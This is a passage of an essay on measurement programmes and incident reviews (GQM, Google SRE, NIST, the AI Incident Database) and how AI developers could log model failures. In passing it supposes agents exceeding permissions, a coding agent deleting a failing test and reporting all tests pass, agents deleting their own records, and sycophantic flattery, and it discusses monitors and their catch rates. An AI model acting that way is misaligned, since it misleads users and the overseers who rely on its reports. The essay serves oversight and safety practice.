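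Suppose the company confirms 30 breaches in 2 million sessions in the first quarter, or 15 per million, and its monitors catch half of the staged breaches. In the second quarter it confirms 40 breaches in 2.5 million sessions, or 16 per million, and the monitors catch 80% of the staged ones. If the first quarter is set to 100, the confirmed rate rises to 107. Dividing each rate by the share of staged breaches caught gives an estimated true rate of 30 per million in the first quarter and 20 in the second, a fall from 100 to 67. This assumes that monitors found all the confirmed breaches and that real breaches are as easy to catch as staged ones, which is probably optimistic. The company should decide before the first quarter ends which rate it will use to judge progress, so that no one can choose the more flattering one afterwards.

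The third question is included because the other two concern what agents do, and answering them would not reveal a limit that is written down but not enforced. The table omits transcript length and the number of commands an agent issues because, although both are easy to collect, neither would help answer any of the questions.

Goethert and Hayes (2001), in *Experiences in Implementing Measurement Programs*, add a step between the questions and the metrics. At the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, they asked workshop participants to sketch the graph they wanted to see and say which decisions would depend on it. They found that working back from a graph to the data was easier for people than going straight to the data. Agreeing on definitions still took effort. In one company with units from Tokyo to Argentina, one unit's "project" was another's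 "task". Teams at an AI developer could likewise mean different things by "session".

A company can still write good questions for a goal that doesn't matter to its business. Basili, Heidrich and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that the original method did not link measurement to business goals, and propose an extension that does. A more serious limitation for safety is that GQM only provides metrics for questions somebody thought to ask. The scope metrics above would not detect an agent that stayed within its permissions but lied about its results. GQM suits the common, well-understood failures that Macrae would count in bulk, but a company still needs written reports for surprising failures.

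### Matching the data to the team at Contel

A well-chosen metric is still useless to a team that can't produce it. *Lessons learned in building a corporate metrics program* (Pfleeger, 1993) describes how the technology centre of Contel, an American telephone company, took metrics from an idea to standard procedure across the corporation, starting with pilot projects. Pfleeger matched the metrics to each project's process maturity, meaning how well defined and repeatable its way of working was, so that each project collected only what it was able to supply. For example, a team with no agreed written requirements can't count how often they change, and will guess if a form asks for the number.

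For AI agents, this means a team can't count breaches of scope until it has written down what its agents are permitted to do. It could start by counting sessions and logging the incidents people notice. Once it also stores transcripts in a common form, it could test how many breaches its monitors catch.

*Software Metrics Programs*, another page from Queen Mary, also argues for starting with what exists, because an organisation that already records its software defects has the basics of a metrics programme. It recommends first separating faults from failures. A fault is a flaw in the system, such as a missing permission check, and a failure is what goes wrong when the system runs, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. One fault can cause many failures, so a log that mixes the two cannot show how many faults the company needs to fix.

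Under Contel's rule, the teams with the least orderly processes would supply the least data, though they may well be the most dangerous. They would also have a reason to stay disorderly if they disliked being measured. To deal with this, a company could set each team a deadline for putting its agents' permissions in writing, and require everyone to report serious incidents in the meantime. Pfleeger's account is an insider's description of Contel alone, and doesn't compare it with a similar company that asked every project for the same data.

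### What separated a successful programme from an unsuccessful one

Most published accounts of measurement programmes come from companies that were pleased with their own programmes. Hall and Fenton (1997), in *Implementing effective software metrics programs*, compared two organisations, one of which was struggling. Hall (1998) gives the details in a doctoral thesis, *The Critical Success Factors of Quality Assurance and Measurement Practice*. Both were large British organisations with more than 400 software staff each. "Embedded Systems" was an engineering company that wrote mostly safety-critical software, and "Information Systems" ran large data-processing systems.

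Embedded Systems introduced measurement in one department because it had outside funding to try an established method. It used Goal Question Metric (GQM) and automated much of the data collection. Information Systems set up a central group that told every development team what to collect, mainly because senior managers wanted to monitor productivity. The company ran no pilot and collected more data than Embedded Systems, much of it on paper. Hall and the companies judged the programme at Embedded Systems successful and the one at Information Systems not yet successful.

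| | Embedded Systems | Information Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Staff affected by the programme | 24 | 125 |
| Staff who answered the survey | 20 | 103 |
| Found measurement very or quite useful | 90% | 60% |
| Developers who found it useful | 80% | 50% |
| Thought the data accurate | 40% | 18% |
| Thought people manipulated the data at least occasionally | 60% | 77% |
| Said they received feedback | 30% | 18% |

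Half of the developers in the struggling programme still thought measurement was useful. Hall concludes that developers respond to the programme they experience, and that managers are wrong to assume developers will resist any measurement. At Information Systems, 87% of senior managers were positive about measurement, but only 40% of middle managers were.

The successful programme was far from perfect. At Embedded Systems, 70% of managers said the company collected data on coding effort, but only 20% of developers knew this and none thought they were involved in supplying it. As Hall notes, it is hard to see how such data could be accurate without the developers' involvement.

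The comparison is suggestive at best. The 80% figure for developers at Embedded Systems is eight people out of ten. A programme for 24 people is also easier to run well than one for 125, and Hall allows that the wider programme might last longer once it had matured. Managers at Information Systems replaced the covers of her questionnaires so that they looked like an internal evaluation, which may have made staff more guarded and their answers more positive than their real opinions. Most important, neither company would disclose how the quality of its software had changed, so Hall could show that one programme was better liked and more used, but not that it produced better software.

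After seeing Hall's results and being taken over by a company with a more established programme, Information Systems moved responsibility to the development teams, cut the list of metrics and turned the central group into advisers. Embedded Systems began extending its programme to its other software teams. Both changes are consistent with the argument for starting with one team, though they came too late in the study for her to measure their effects.

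Larger studies collected less detail about each company. For *Measurement programs in software development*, Gopal and colleagues (2002) surveyed software professionals and measured a programme's success by the use of metrics in decisions and by improved performance. Using regression, they found that organisational factors, such as management support, and technical factors, such as data quality, were both associated with success. A survey like this can't establish which came first, because managers may also give more support to a programme that is already working.

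Niessink and van Vliet, in *Measurement program success factors revisited* (2001), argued from case studies that most advice covered only how a programme is run internally, such as introducing it gradually and training people. A programme can follow all of that advice and still be worthless if nobody acts on the results. Niessink and van Vliet therefore added external factors, including whether the organisation acts on what it learns and then checks the effect of the change. Hospitals that collected thousands of reports of falls but changed little had the same problem.

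The evidence for the standard advice is weaker than the agreement on it suggests. *Implementing Software Metrics Programs*, a survey of the literature, found that practitioners had done most of the research, generally without formal methods, and had concentrated on starting programmes and collecting data. In ISACA's *Understanding Software Metric Use*, a survey of 126 managers, developers and metrics coordinators, the three groups saw the benefits of metrics differently, so managers can't rely on their own impressions of how a programme is going.

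### Do most programmes fail within two years?

Writers on software measurement often repeat that about 80% of programmes fail, usually within two years. The claim goes back largely to Howard Rubin, an American consultant. In *The Top 10 Mistakes in IT Measurement*, Rubin (1996) wrote that failures outnumbered successes by "about 5 or 6 to 1" in his data from the previous ten years, so only one programme in six survived and provided value after two years.

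Goethert and Hayes repeated the claim in 2001 as "four in five", citing a 1997 work by Pitts that drew on Rubin's data. They define a success as a programme that lasts more than two years and affects business decisions. Their figure is slightly lower than Rubin's ratios of 5 to 1 and 6 to 1, which mean that 83% and 86% of programmes fail. Hall also mentions a failure rate of up to 80%, but credits it to a 1992 source, Kearney, and applies it to quality assurance and measurement programmes together. This makes it weak support for a claim about measurement alone.

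Under this definition of success, a programme that collects data for ten years without influencing a decision is a failure, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of programmes shut down within two years. A team that measured something for 18 months, fixed the problem and stopped on purpose would also count as a failure. NASA's laboratory was a success by the same definition, although it closed.

Neither Rubin's statement nor Goethert and Hayes's summary of it describes how he selected the companies or decided whether a programme had influenced their decisions. Hall's general complaint about consultancies, that their data is rarely public and its scientific basis isn't always clear, applies here. Published case studies are biased towards success, because companies seldom write up their failures. *Successes and failures*, also from Queen Mary, says that convincing accounts of a long-term payback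 from metrics are "almost non-existent". Many programmes probably failed, but the 80% figure is too poorly documented to treat as a measured rate or to use in forecasting whether an AI developer's programme will fail.

The reasons programmes failed are better supported than the failure rate, because independent accounts agree on them. Goethert and Hayes list the lack of a link to business goals, data that nobody acted on, high costs and managers who lost interest. NASA's laboratory had at least the last of these problems. *Successes and failures* puts the typical overhead of metrics at 4% to 8% of a project and says they are among the first things dropped when deadlines slip.

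### When people work to the number

Goethert and Hayes's list also includes programmes that encouraged the wrong behaviour. The general principle is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If an AI developer paid team leaders a bonus for having fewer confirmed incidents, the easiest way to earn it would be to classify more incidents as near misses.

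Robert Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996) explains how a metric can improve while overall performance worsens, without anyone cheating. Most jobs involve several tasks that matter, and a manager can usually measure only some of them. When the manager rewards the measured tasks, employees shift time to them from the others. At first the organisation may benefit, because people work harder overall. Past some point, the harm from neglecting the unmeasured tasks outweighs the benefit of the extra effort, but the manager doesn't see this because the metric keeps improving.

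A reviewer who works 40 hours a week might spend 20 hours checking 60 flags from a monitor, at 20 minutes each, and 20 hours investigating four incidents in depth. If her manager starts judging her by the number of flags she clears, she might spend 35 hours clearing 105 flags and have five hours left for one investigation. Her measured output would rise by 75%, but the company would learn the causes of one incident a week instead of four.

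Austin argues that rewarding people on partial measurements distorts their work. Rewards would not have this effect if the manager could observe everything that mattered, but in skilled work that is rarely possible or affordable. Adding a second metric, such as the number of investigations, helps a little, but a reviewer could then raise the count with shallow ones.

Austin's remedy is to separate metrics that inform people from metrics that motivate them. A team can use its breach rate to decide which permission to fix next, and if no one's pay depends on the rate, nobody gains by distorting it. A target can also apply to a system instead of a person, as internet companies' reliability targets do, although someone is usually responsible for the system.

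NASA's experience gives this remedy some support. The laboratory promised not to use the data to judge individuals. Its researchers had feared that programmers would behave differently when studied, but after several years they had seen no sign of it. They still warned that the accuracy of the data would always be suspect.

Hall's results show that such a restriction may not be enough. Neither of the two companies she studied admitted to using the data to judge individuals, yet most of the staff in both believed that someone manipulated it, and they suspected managers more often than developers. Hall did not check the data itself for manipulation. But in her wider survey, 6% of managers said that their company used measurement data to assess individuals and 5% said that it affected salaries, so some of the suspicion was probably justified. Austin recognised that data a manager collects to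 learn from can later be used to judge people, and that employees know this.

NASA's laboratory eventually eased this worry by letting CSC, the contractor whose programmers filled in the forms, run the database. Basili and colleagues write that CSC felt more comfortable about how the data was used once it was responsible for building the database. An AI developer could similarly let each team keep its own detailed records and report only its totals to management. The safety team would still need its own copy of the records of serious incidents, because a team that holds the only copy can alter it to look better.

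## Incident reviews and reliability targets in internet companies since 2003

AI developers run large online services, so they already had engineers to handle outages and security staff to handle break-ins when they began to log model misbehaviour. Much of the routine for outages comes from Google, which in 2003 put software engineers in charge of keeping its services running and called the work site reliability engineering (SRE). Many older measurement programmes collected data that nobody acted on, but Google can stop a product team from releasing new features if the reliability figures are bad enough.

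Google's best-known guidance on site reliability engineering (SRE) is about a decade old, and the company's *Site Reliability Engineering* page now advertises a completely rewritten edition. But the basic methods have lasted. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes reliability targets and error budgets as still the industry standard.

### From an alert to a written review

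Engineers take turns being on call, responding at any hour when automatic monitoring sends an alert. They first limit the damage, often by undoing the latest change, before looking for the cause. The incident's severity level determines how many other people they call in. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, for example, groups the software company's most serious incidents as S1 and S2.

Afterwards someone may have to write a review, which engineers call a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to agree on the triggers before anything goes wrong, and lists common ones:

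- users experience downtime or poor service beyond a set threshold;
- the service loses any data;
- the on-call engineer has to intervene, for example by reversing a release;
- the problem takes longer than a set time to resolve;
- monitoring fails, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem.

Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for a review. Requiring a review when monitoring fails is especially useful for AI developers, because the team must then investigate why no alarm went off, even if the event did little harm.

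Google's sample review, reproduced in Conf42 (2022) slides, describes an outage at a fictional Shakespeare search engine. A newly discovered sonnet brought a rush of visitors, failed searches used up the servers' resources, and the site went down for 66 minutes, losing an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The form has fields for the date, authors, summary, impact and root causes. Its status line lists the document as complete but the follow-up actions as in progress, so the incident stays open after the write-up is finished.

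In a blameless review, the writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. To give the company something to fix, the writer might say that the release tool accepted a bad setting without checking it, rather than that an engineer carelessly released the setting. Google considers an unchecked review almost worthless. Once the review is written, senior engineers check whether the analysis of the cause goes deep enough and whether the fixes have the right priority.

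Google also tries to show staff that candour is safe. In 2014 an engineer told a company meeting how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Thousands of colleagues applauded, including the founders, and he received two small bonuses from his peers. Google also recommends rewarding good reviews in performance assessments. This is riskier because, by Robert Austin's argument about partial measurement, engineers might write up many easy incidents and neglect the hard ones.

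Google suggests a trial period with a few complete reviews to win over sceptics and help a team decide which events deserve one. A later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, recommends starting with a very basic procedure and adjusting it. Both chapters credit blameless reviews with making Google's services more reliable, but the company doesn't compare its teams with any that worked differently.

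Reviewers who look only for a broken component may find nothing. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on safety engineering because major outages can happen without any component failing. Likewise, neither the machines nor the model had failed when Anthropic ran evaluations that were online by mistake.

### The error budget

A service level objective is a target for how reliable a service should be, such as working 99.9% of the time. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows:

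error budget = (1 − target) × total time or requests

A 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days, according to Google's *Availability Table*. A 99% target allows 7.2 hours. Teams can also count failed requests instead of minutes. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target that receives 3 million requests in four weeks and may fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of this allowance.

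The target is below 100% because a team that could tolerate no failures could never release a change. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Product teams want to release quickly and operations teams want stability, and the error budget gives them a rule they can agree on in advance. A Google engineer wrote in 2015 for the computing association USENIX that this took the politics out of deciding how much risk to allow.

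Thurgood's model policy stops all releases except urgent and security fixes once a service has used up its four-week error budget, until the service is back within its target. The team must work on reliability if its own bug caused the problem, but it may continue building features if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network failure. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a review that sets at least one top-priority action. For a service with a 99.9% target, a complete outage of just over eight minutes would pass that threshold. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

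Some teams stop releases less readily. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort and suggests first moving an agreed share of engineers' time from features to reliability. Another Google Cloud post describes a team that blocks releases only when the 30-day error budget is used up and nobody has found the root cause.

The budget also helps a team decide what to fix first. *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service whose database server fails once in five years, with each failure using 65% of a four-week budget. A bad release uses 13% but happens two or three times a year. Averaged over a year, server failures use 13% of a budget and bad releases use 26% to 39%, so the team should work on releases first, even though a single server failure uses more of the budget than a single bad release.

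Google recommends introducing reliability targets in stages. A team starts with one application and the logs it already has, and can base its first target on current performance. In one example, 97.123% of requests succeed, so the team begins with a target of 97%. Product managers, developers and the people who run the service all have to accept the target and what happens when the team misses it. Otherwise, the target is just another reported figure. A team that wants a stricter target but can't yet meet it can track it as "aspirational", with no obligation to act. An AI developer could introduce a safety target the same way, as long as it sets a date for the target to become binding.

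Google also tells teams to compare the error budget with complaints. In one example, a service received 40 support tickets in a day without losing any of its error budget. The tickets may have had nothing to do with reliability, or the metric may have missed a real failure.

### How security teams handle incidents

Security teams follow a different routine because they may face an attacker. In 2012, NIST described it as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. If someone stole an employee's password, for example, the team would find the machines the thief had used, disconnect them, remove anything the thief had installed, restore clean copies and then discuss what to change.

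Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of NIST's SP 800-61. They explain that the old cycle suited incidents that were rare and over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so waiting until the end to learn from an incident leaves the organisation exposed. Of the new version's six functions, Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Staff share lessons from any function as soon as they learn them.

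| | Reliability review | Security investigation |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | Restore the service | Contain the attack, sometimes after watching the attacker to learn more |
| Who may read it | As many colleagues as could learn from it | Authorised staff only |
| Evidence | Whatever explains the outage | Data whose origin and integrity the team can demonstrate, kept with possible prosecution in mind |
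| People involved | Presumed to have meant well | The team tells human resources about malicious insiders, and may notify the police |

Security teams have good reasons for secrecy. Their records can describe weaknesses that other attackers could exploit, or name users who may have behaved improperly. Watching an attacker is risky because the intruder may reach other systems in the meantime, so Nelson and colleagues advise teams to consult lawyers first.

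An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems creates work for both the security and reliability teams. Under security rules, the researchers who train the model might never read the review, but under reliability rules, the whole engineering department might read how the break-in worked. A company could avoid both problems by restricting access to the full record and circulating a version without the exploitable details.

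NIST's definition of an incident includes violations of security policy, so it could cover an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. But all seven examples in NIST's guide involve an attacker, so a security team that relies on them might overlook an agent that exceeded its permissions without being attacked. NIST's planned revision for AI could clarify whether such cases count as incidents.

### Why average repair times mislead

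Many companies judge their incident handling by mean time to repair (MTTR), the average time from the start of an incident to its resolution, but a few very long incidents dominate this average. If a company has ten incidents in a quarter, nine lasting 30 minutes and one lasting ten hours, the average is 87 minutes. If a new tool makes every repair 10% faster the next quarter, but two of the ten incidents happen to be long ones, the average rises to about 130 minutes and the tool appears to have made things worse.

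In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič tested how often this kind of error occurs. He drew two random samples of real incident durations, shortened every incident in one of them by 10%, compared the averages, and repeated this many times. Because he had built the improvement into the data, a useful metric should have detected it nearly every time. He concludes that average repair times are poorly suited to judging changes or following trends.

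His data included 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents from three companies, according to slides from a USENIX conference. In 2019 alone, the companies had 173, 103 and 609. A rough calculation shows that a year's incidents are too few to reliably detect a 10% improvement in average duration. It assumes that the standard deviation of the durations is twice their mean, as it might be with a few very long incidents. With 103 incidents before the improvement and 103 after, the measured average would still be longer afterward about 35% of the time. With 609 in each period, this would happen about 18% of the time. A company would need around 5,700 incidents in each period for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few AI developers will have that many serious incidents to compare.

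*Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis using the same kind of simulation, argues that companies should keep measuring incidents but work out how large a sample they need. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, also want better metrics, and warn that average repair times and raw incident counts create perverse incentives when managers use them to reward staff.

The share of incidents that meet a criterion is often steadier than an average, because an extreme incident counts no more than any other. GitLab aims to detect more than 80% of its serious incidents before a customer reports them. An incident qualifies only if an automatic alert fired before or when someone declared it, so staff can't improve the figure by attaching an alert afterwards. If the true share were 80%, the observed share among 100 incidents would usually fall between 72% and 88% by chance. The share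 leaves out incidents that nobody found.

DORA, a research programme at Google, relies on surveys of software professionals instead of companies' incident logs. Its 2025 report used five measures: how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, how quickly it recovers from a failed release, what share of releases need immediate repair, and what share are unplanned fixes for problems users noticed. Surveys of thousands of people can show which practices tend to go with fast, stable releases. Like the surveys of measurement programmes, they can't establish cause, and respondents are judging their own teams. DORA's measures also wouldn't detect that a model had misled its users if nobody noticed.

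### What carries over to AI incidents

On-call duty, review triggers and tracked follow-up actions can be applied to AI incidents with little change, and AI companies already published reviews of their models' failures in 2025. The blameless rule should protect staff but not the model. A reviewer can reasonably assume that the engineer who set up a test meant well, but should not assume the same of an agent that deleted its own records, because the agent's intent is one of the things the review has to determine.

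Failures are much harder to detect in AI models than in websites. When a website goes down, users see errors and complain. Even so, Papapanagiotou and colleagues acknowledge that conventional monitoring finds only known kinds of failure, and Google now uses an AI system to search support tickets and social media for outages that its monitoring missed. When a model misbehaves, the user may still be satisfied. For example, a coding agent might delete a test that its program keeps failing and report that all tests pass. In Google's worked example of a reliability target, a request fails only if the server returns an error code, so the agent's answer would count as a success.

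Engineers may also be unable to reproduce what happened. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and the web pages or files an agent saw may have changed since. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 attempts at a task, repeating the task 100 times gives less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour again. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 attempts. AI developers therefore need to preserve evidence before anyone restores the system, as security teams do. This evidence includes the model version, its settings, the transcript and a copy of the machine's state.

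Error budgets are the hardest of these methods to transfer. They treat failures as interchangeable, which is roughly true of failed requests to a mobile game, but a month of good behaviour can't offset a break-in at a hospital. Any serious control incident should therefore trigger a review and, if necessary, a pause, however much of the budget remains. Even for minor misbehaviour, a budget would penalise teams that improved their monitors, because they would detect more incidents and use it up faster.

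An error budget for the precautions avoids this problem. A company could require monitors to be working for 99.9% of the time that agents are running, allowing 43 minutes of unmonitored operation in 30 days. Once an agent fleet had used up those minutes, the company would start no new sessions until it had fixed the monitors. On-call engineers know how to detect a monitor that stops running, since this is an ordinary outage. They would still need to stage misbehaviour to check that a running monitor catches anything.

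## How AI companies recorded failures up to January 2026

People outside the AI companies built the first shared record of AI failures, mostly from news stories. The companies later developed their own records from systems they already had, such as status pages for outages, compliance hotlines and forms for reporting security flaws.

### The outside record

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed that developers publish case studies of their AI incidents, meaning undesired or unexpected behaviour that caused harm or could have. Microsoft had already published an analysis of its Tay chatbot's failure, but few companies had done anything similar. A company that publishes a failure bears all the embarrassment, though other companies can learn from it too. Suppose publication costs a developer $1 million in bad press and saves each of five competitors $400,000. The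 industry gains $1 million overall, but the developer is worse off.

Brundage and colleagues wanted a neutral third party to collect reports of failures under a confidentiality agreement and remove the companies' names, much as NASA does for pilots. They also pointed out that publishing some incidents doesn't prove that a company has published all of them.

The AI Incident Database collects reports that are already public, so it doesn't need companies' cooperation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes its launch with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. Editors group reports of the same event under one number, so 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as one incident. McGregor took the idea from aviation's accident database and from the public list of software security flaws, which gives each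 flaw a number anyone can cite. In McGregor's example, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and learn that a user was once arrested after software turned "good morning" into "attack them".

By 2024 the database held over 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Researchers downloaded all 874 incidents in the database on 13 January 2025 for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that most of the reports come from news and trade media, so a failure usually has to become public and interest a journalist before it can enter the database. If an agent deleted a test on a company's own servers, the incident would probably never appear there. McGregor hoped that researchers could follow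 how the rate of policing incidents, for example, changes over time, but changes in press interest also affect how many incidents are reported. The database is therefore better for showing developers what kinds of failure to test for than for measuring how often failures happen.

McGregor had also expected companies to contribute records. In 2026 he wrote that this had not happened as he hoped, and blamed the risk of lawsuits. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. After a chatbot reveals a customer's address, for example, engineers might receive a new rule about which records it can open. This fixes the fault, but engineers who see only the rule may not understand its purpose and may later remove it. The lawyers would also decide which failures the engineers hear about, so someone responsible for safety should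 read the original reports as well.

### Anthropic's record of its own lapses

Anthropic lists several ways for outsiders to report problems, including a form for security flaws, a bounty programme that pays people who find them, and an email address for users' safety complaints. These reports are useful for building an incident log, but a company that stores them separately may not realise that a complaint and a bounty claim describe the same fault.

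Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, sets out the tests and safeguards that the company requires as its models become more capable. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that staff could report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic would track and investigate every report and document what it did about those it confirmed. The officer would promptly tell the board about cases that posed a material risk and could put minor ones in a quarterly summary. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

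Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported the company's first review of its own compliance, and Anthropic listed four shortfalls on a page of policy updates. This record is an incident log with severity levels, but it covers only failures of procedure.

| Shortfall | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified the deadline and extended the interval to six months |
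| It replaced the placeholder tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, which the old wording may have required | Clarified the wording |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin in the old policy, a sixfold increase in scale | Noted in the new policy that its methods could not yet predict such margins confidently |

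Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. The missing techniques could matter more than the late tests, because leaving them out makes a model look less capable than it is. One such technique, best-of-N, gives the model several attempts and keeps the best. If a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one success. An attacker who can recognise a successful answer would keep trying until the model produced one.

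In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed or clarified the policy. This can be sensible when a rule is bad, and the company said that the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. But a company that always responds to a breach by loosening the rule will have a clean record and weaker precautions. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued that the new testing commitment was weaker than the original and that Anthropic should promise a full assessment at least every six months. A log can help outsiders judge whether a change was justified if each entry records whether the company changed its practice or its rule, and why.

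Anthropic was candid about small matters in the list, but it chose what to include and graded the severity itself. All four entries concern what the company did rather than anything a model did.

### Good metrics and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a short explanation and then a longer review.

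Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI wrote that the evaluations generally looked good and that the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked it.

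User preference is a poor test for flattery, because people enjoy being flattered. Someone who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant will probably rate the answer highly and discover the mistake months later. Small tests also miss rare harm. If an update seriously misleads one user in 10,000, a test on 5,000 users has a 61% chance of including nobody it would mislead. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the update would mislead 50,000 of them.

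OpenAI released an update that had good metrics even though a few testers were uneasy about it, and later called this the wrong decision. *Perils of presence*, a commentary that the International Society for Presence Research reposted, describes the overruling of the testers as the most striking admission in OpenAI's review.

This criticism is easier to make in hindsight. To judge how much weight to give the testers' unease, OpenAI would have needed to know how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. An incident log could supply this if it recorded testers' concerns before each release and users' complaints afterwards. If, for example, testers had been uneasy about ten earlier updates and four of those had caused trouble, compared with two of the forty that nobody had questioned, their unease would be a strong warning even if nobody could say exactly what was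 wrong. After the episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests looked good.

### Three faults hidden in normal variation

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run the company's Claude models. The bugs intermittently made the models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes status notes that give dates for two of them. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

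InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that users started complaining in early August, but the complaints looked at first like normal variation in quality. Claude ran on three hardware platforms, so one user could get bad answers while another noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read to investigate.

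A test can easily miss this sort of fault, as a rough calculation shows. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a bug ruins 1% of its answers, its average score falls by 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points from one set of questions to another. Even a daily test would need many days of results to distinguish the bug from chance, although a bug affecting 1% of requests to a popular service would produce a great many bad answers. An error budget like Google's would not have caught the fault either, because the affected requests returned answers rather than error codes.

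Anthropic used its existing outage process to handle the decline in model quality. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, shows it investigating, adding another affected model on 12 September, monitoring its fixes and closing the incident on 17 September, when it published the review. This process was enough to record the decline, but it needed a better trigger, since the first bug had been active for about a month before engineers fixed it. A company could open an investigation whenever complaints about answer quality exceed, say, twice their usual weekly number, regardless of evaluation results. Complaints can rise for other reasons, such as a viral post about a model getting worse, but checking a false alarm does less harm than a month of bad answers.

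### What staff were free to say

Staff who thought their company was taking unacceptable risks had more to lose by speaking up than testers and users, who could complain about a model without accusing anyone. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

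In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to support a culture of open criticism among staff. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for protection for people who go public after other routes have failed.

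OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline by then. OpenAI (2026) says its 24-hour Integrity Line began in April 2024, a month before the dispute became public. But reports go to the company's own compliance team, and the letter's signatories wanted outsiders to receive them too. An internal hotline is also unlikely to reassure people who fear losing their equity if they criticise the company after leaving.

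In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. If it did offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the person could still raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause existed. Being able to reveal the clause is important because a secret restriction can last for years without outsiders being able to object to it.

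### The companies' channels and the law

The 12 January version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and deliberate violations of the company's AI safety rules. Safety concerns include unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

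OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. In its policy, OpenAI recommends that staff first raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion with colleagues. Staff who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line. The team then consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a board committee.

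OpenAI states that this review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it. There is some reason to treat safety concerns differently, since competent engineers can disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and an investigator can't settle that by interviewing witnesses. But for logging incidents, the policy puts its deadlines on the wrong kind of report. A report that an agent has reached the open internet may need an answer within hours, while a false expense claim can usually wait a week.

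The division also depends on intent, which a reporter often can't judge. Someone who finds a monitor switched off may not know whether a colleague did it by accident or to meet a deadline. Pilots' immunity also depends on intent, but the FAA judges that after it receives the report. The Integrity Line accepts both kinds of report, so OpenAI's staff can leave the classification to the compliance team.

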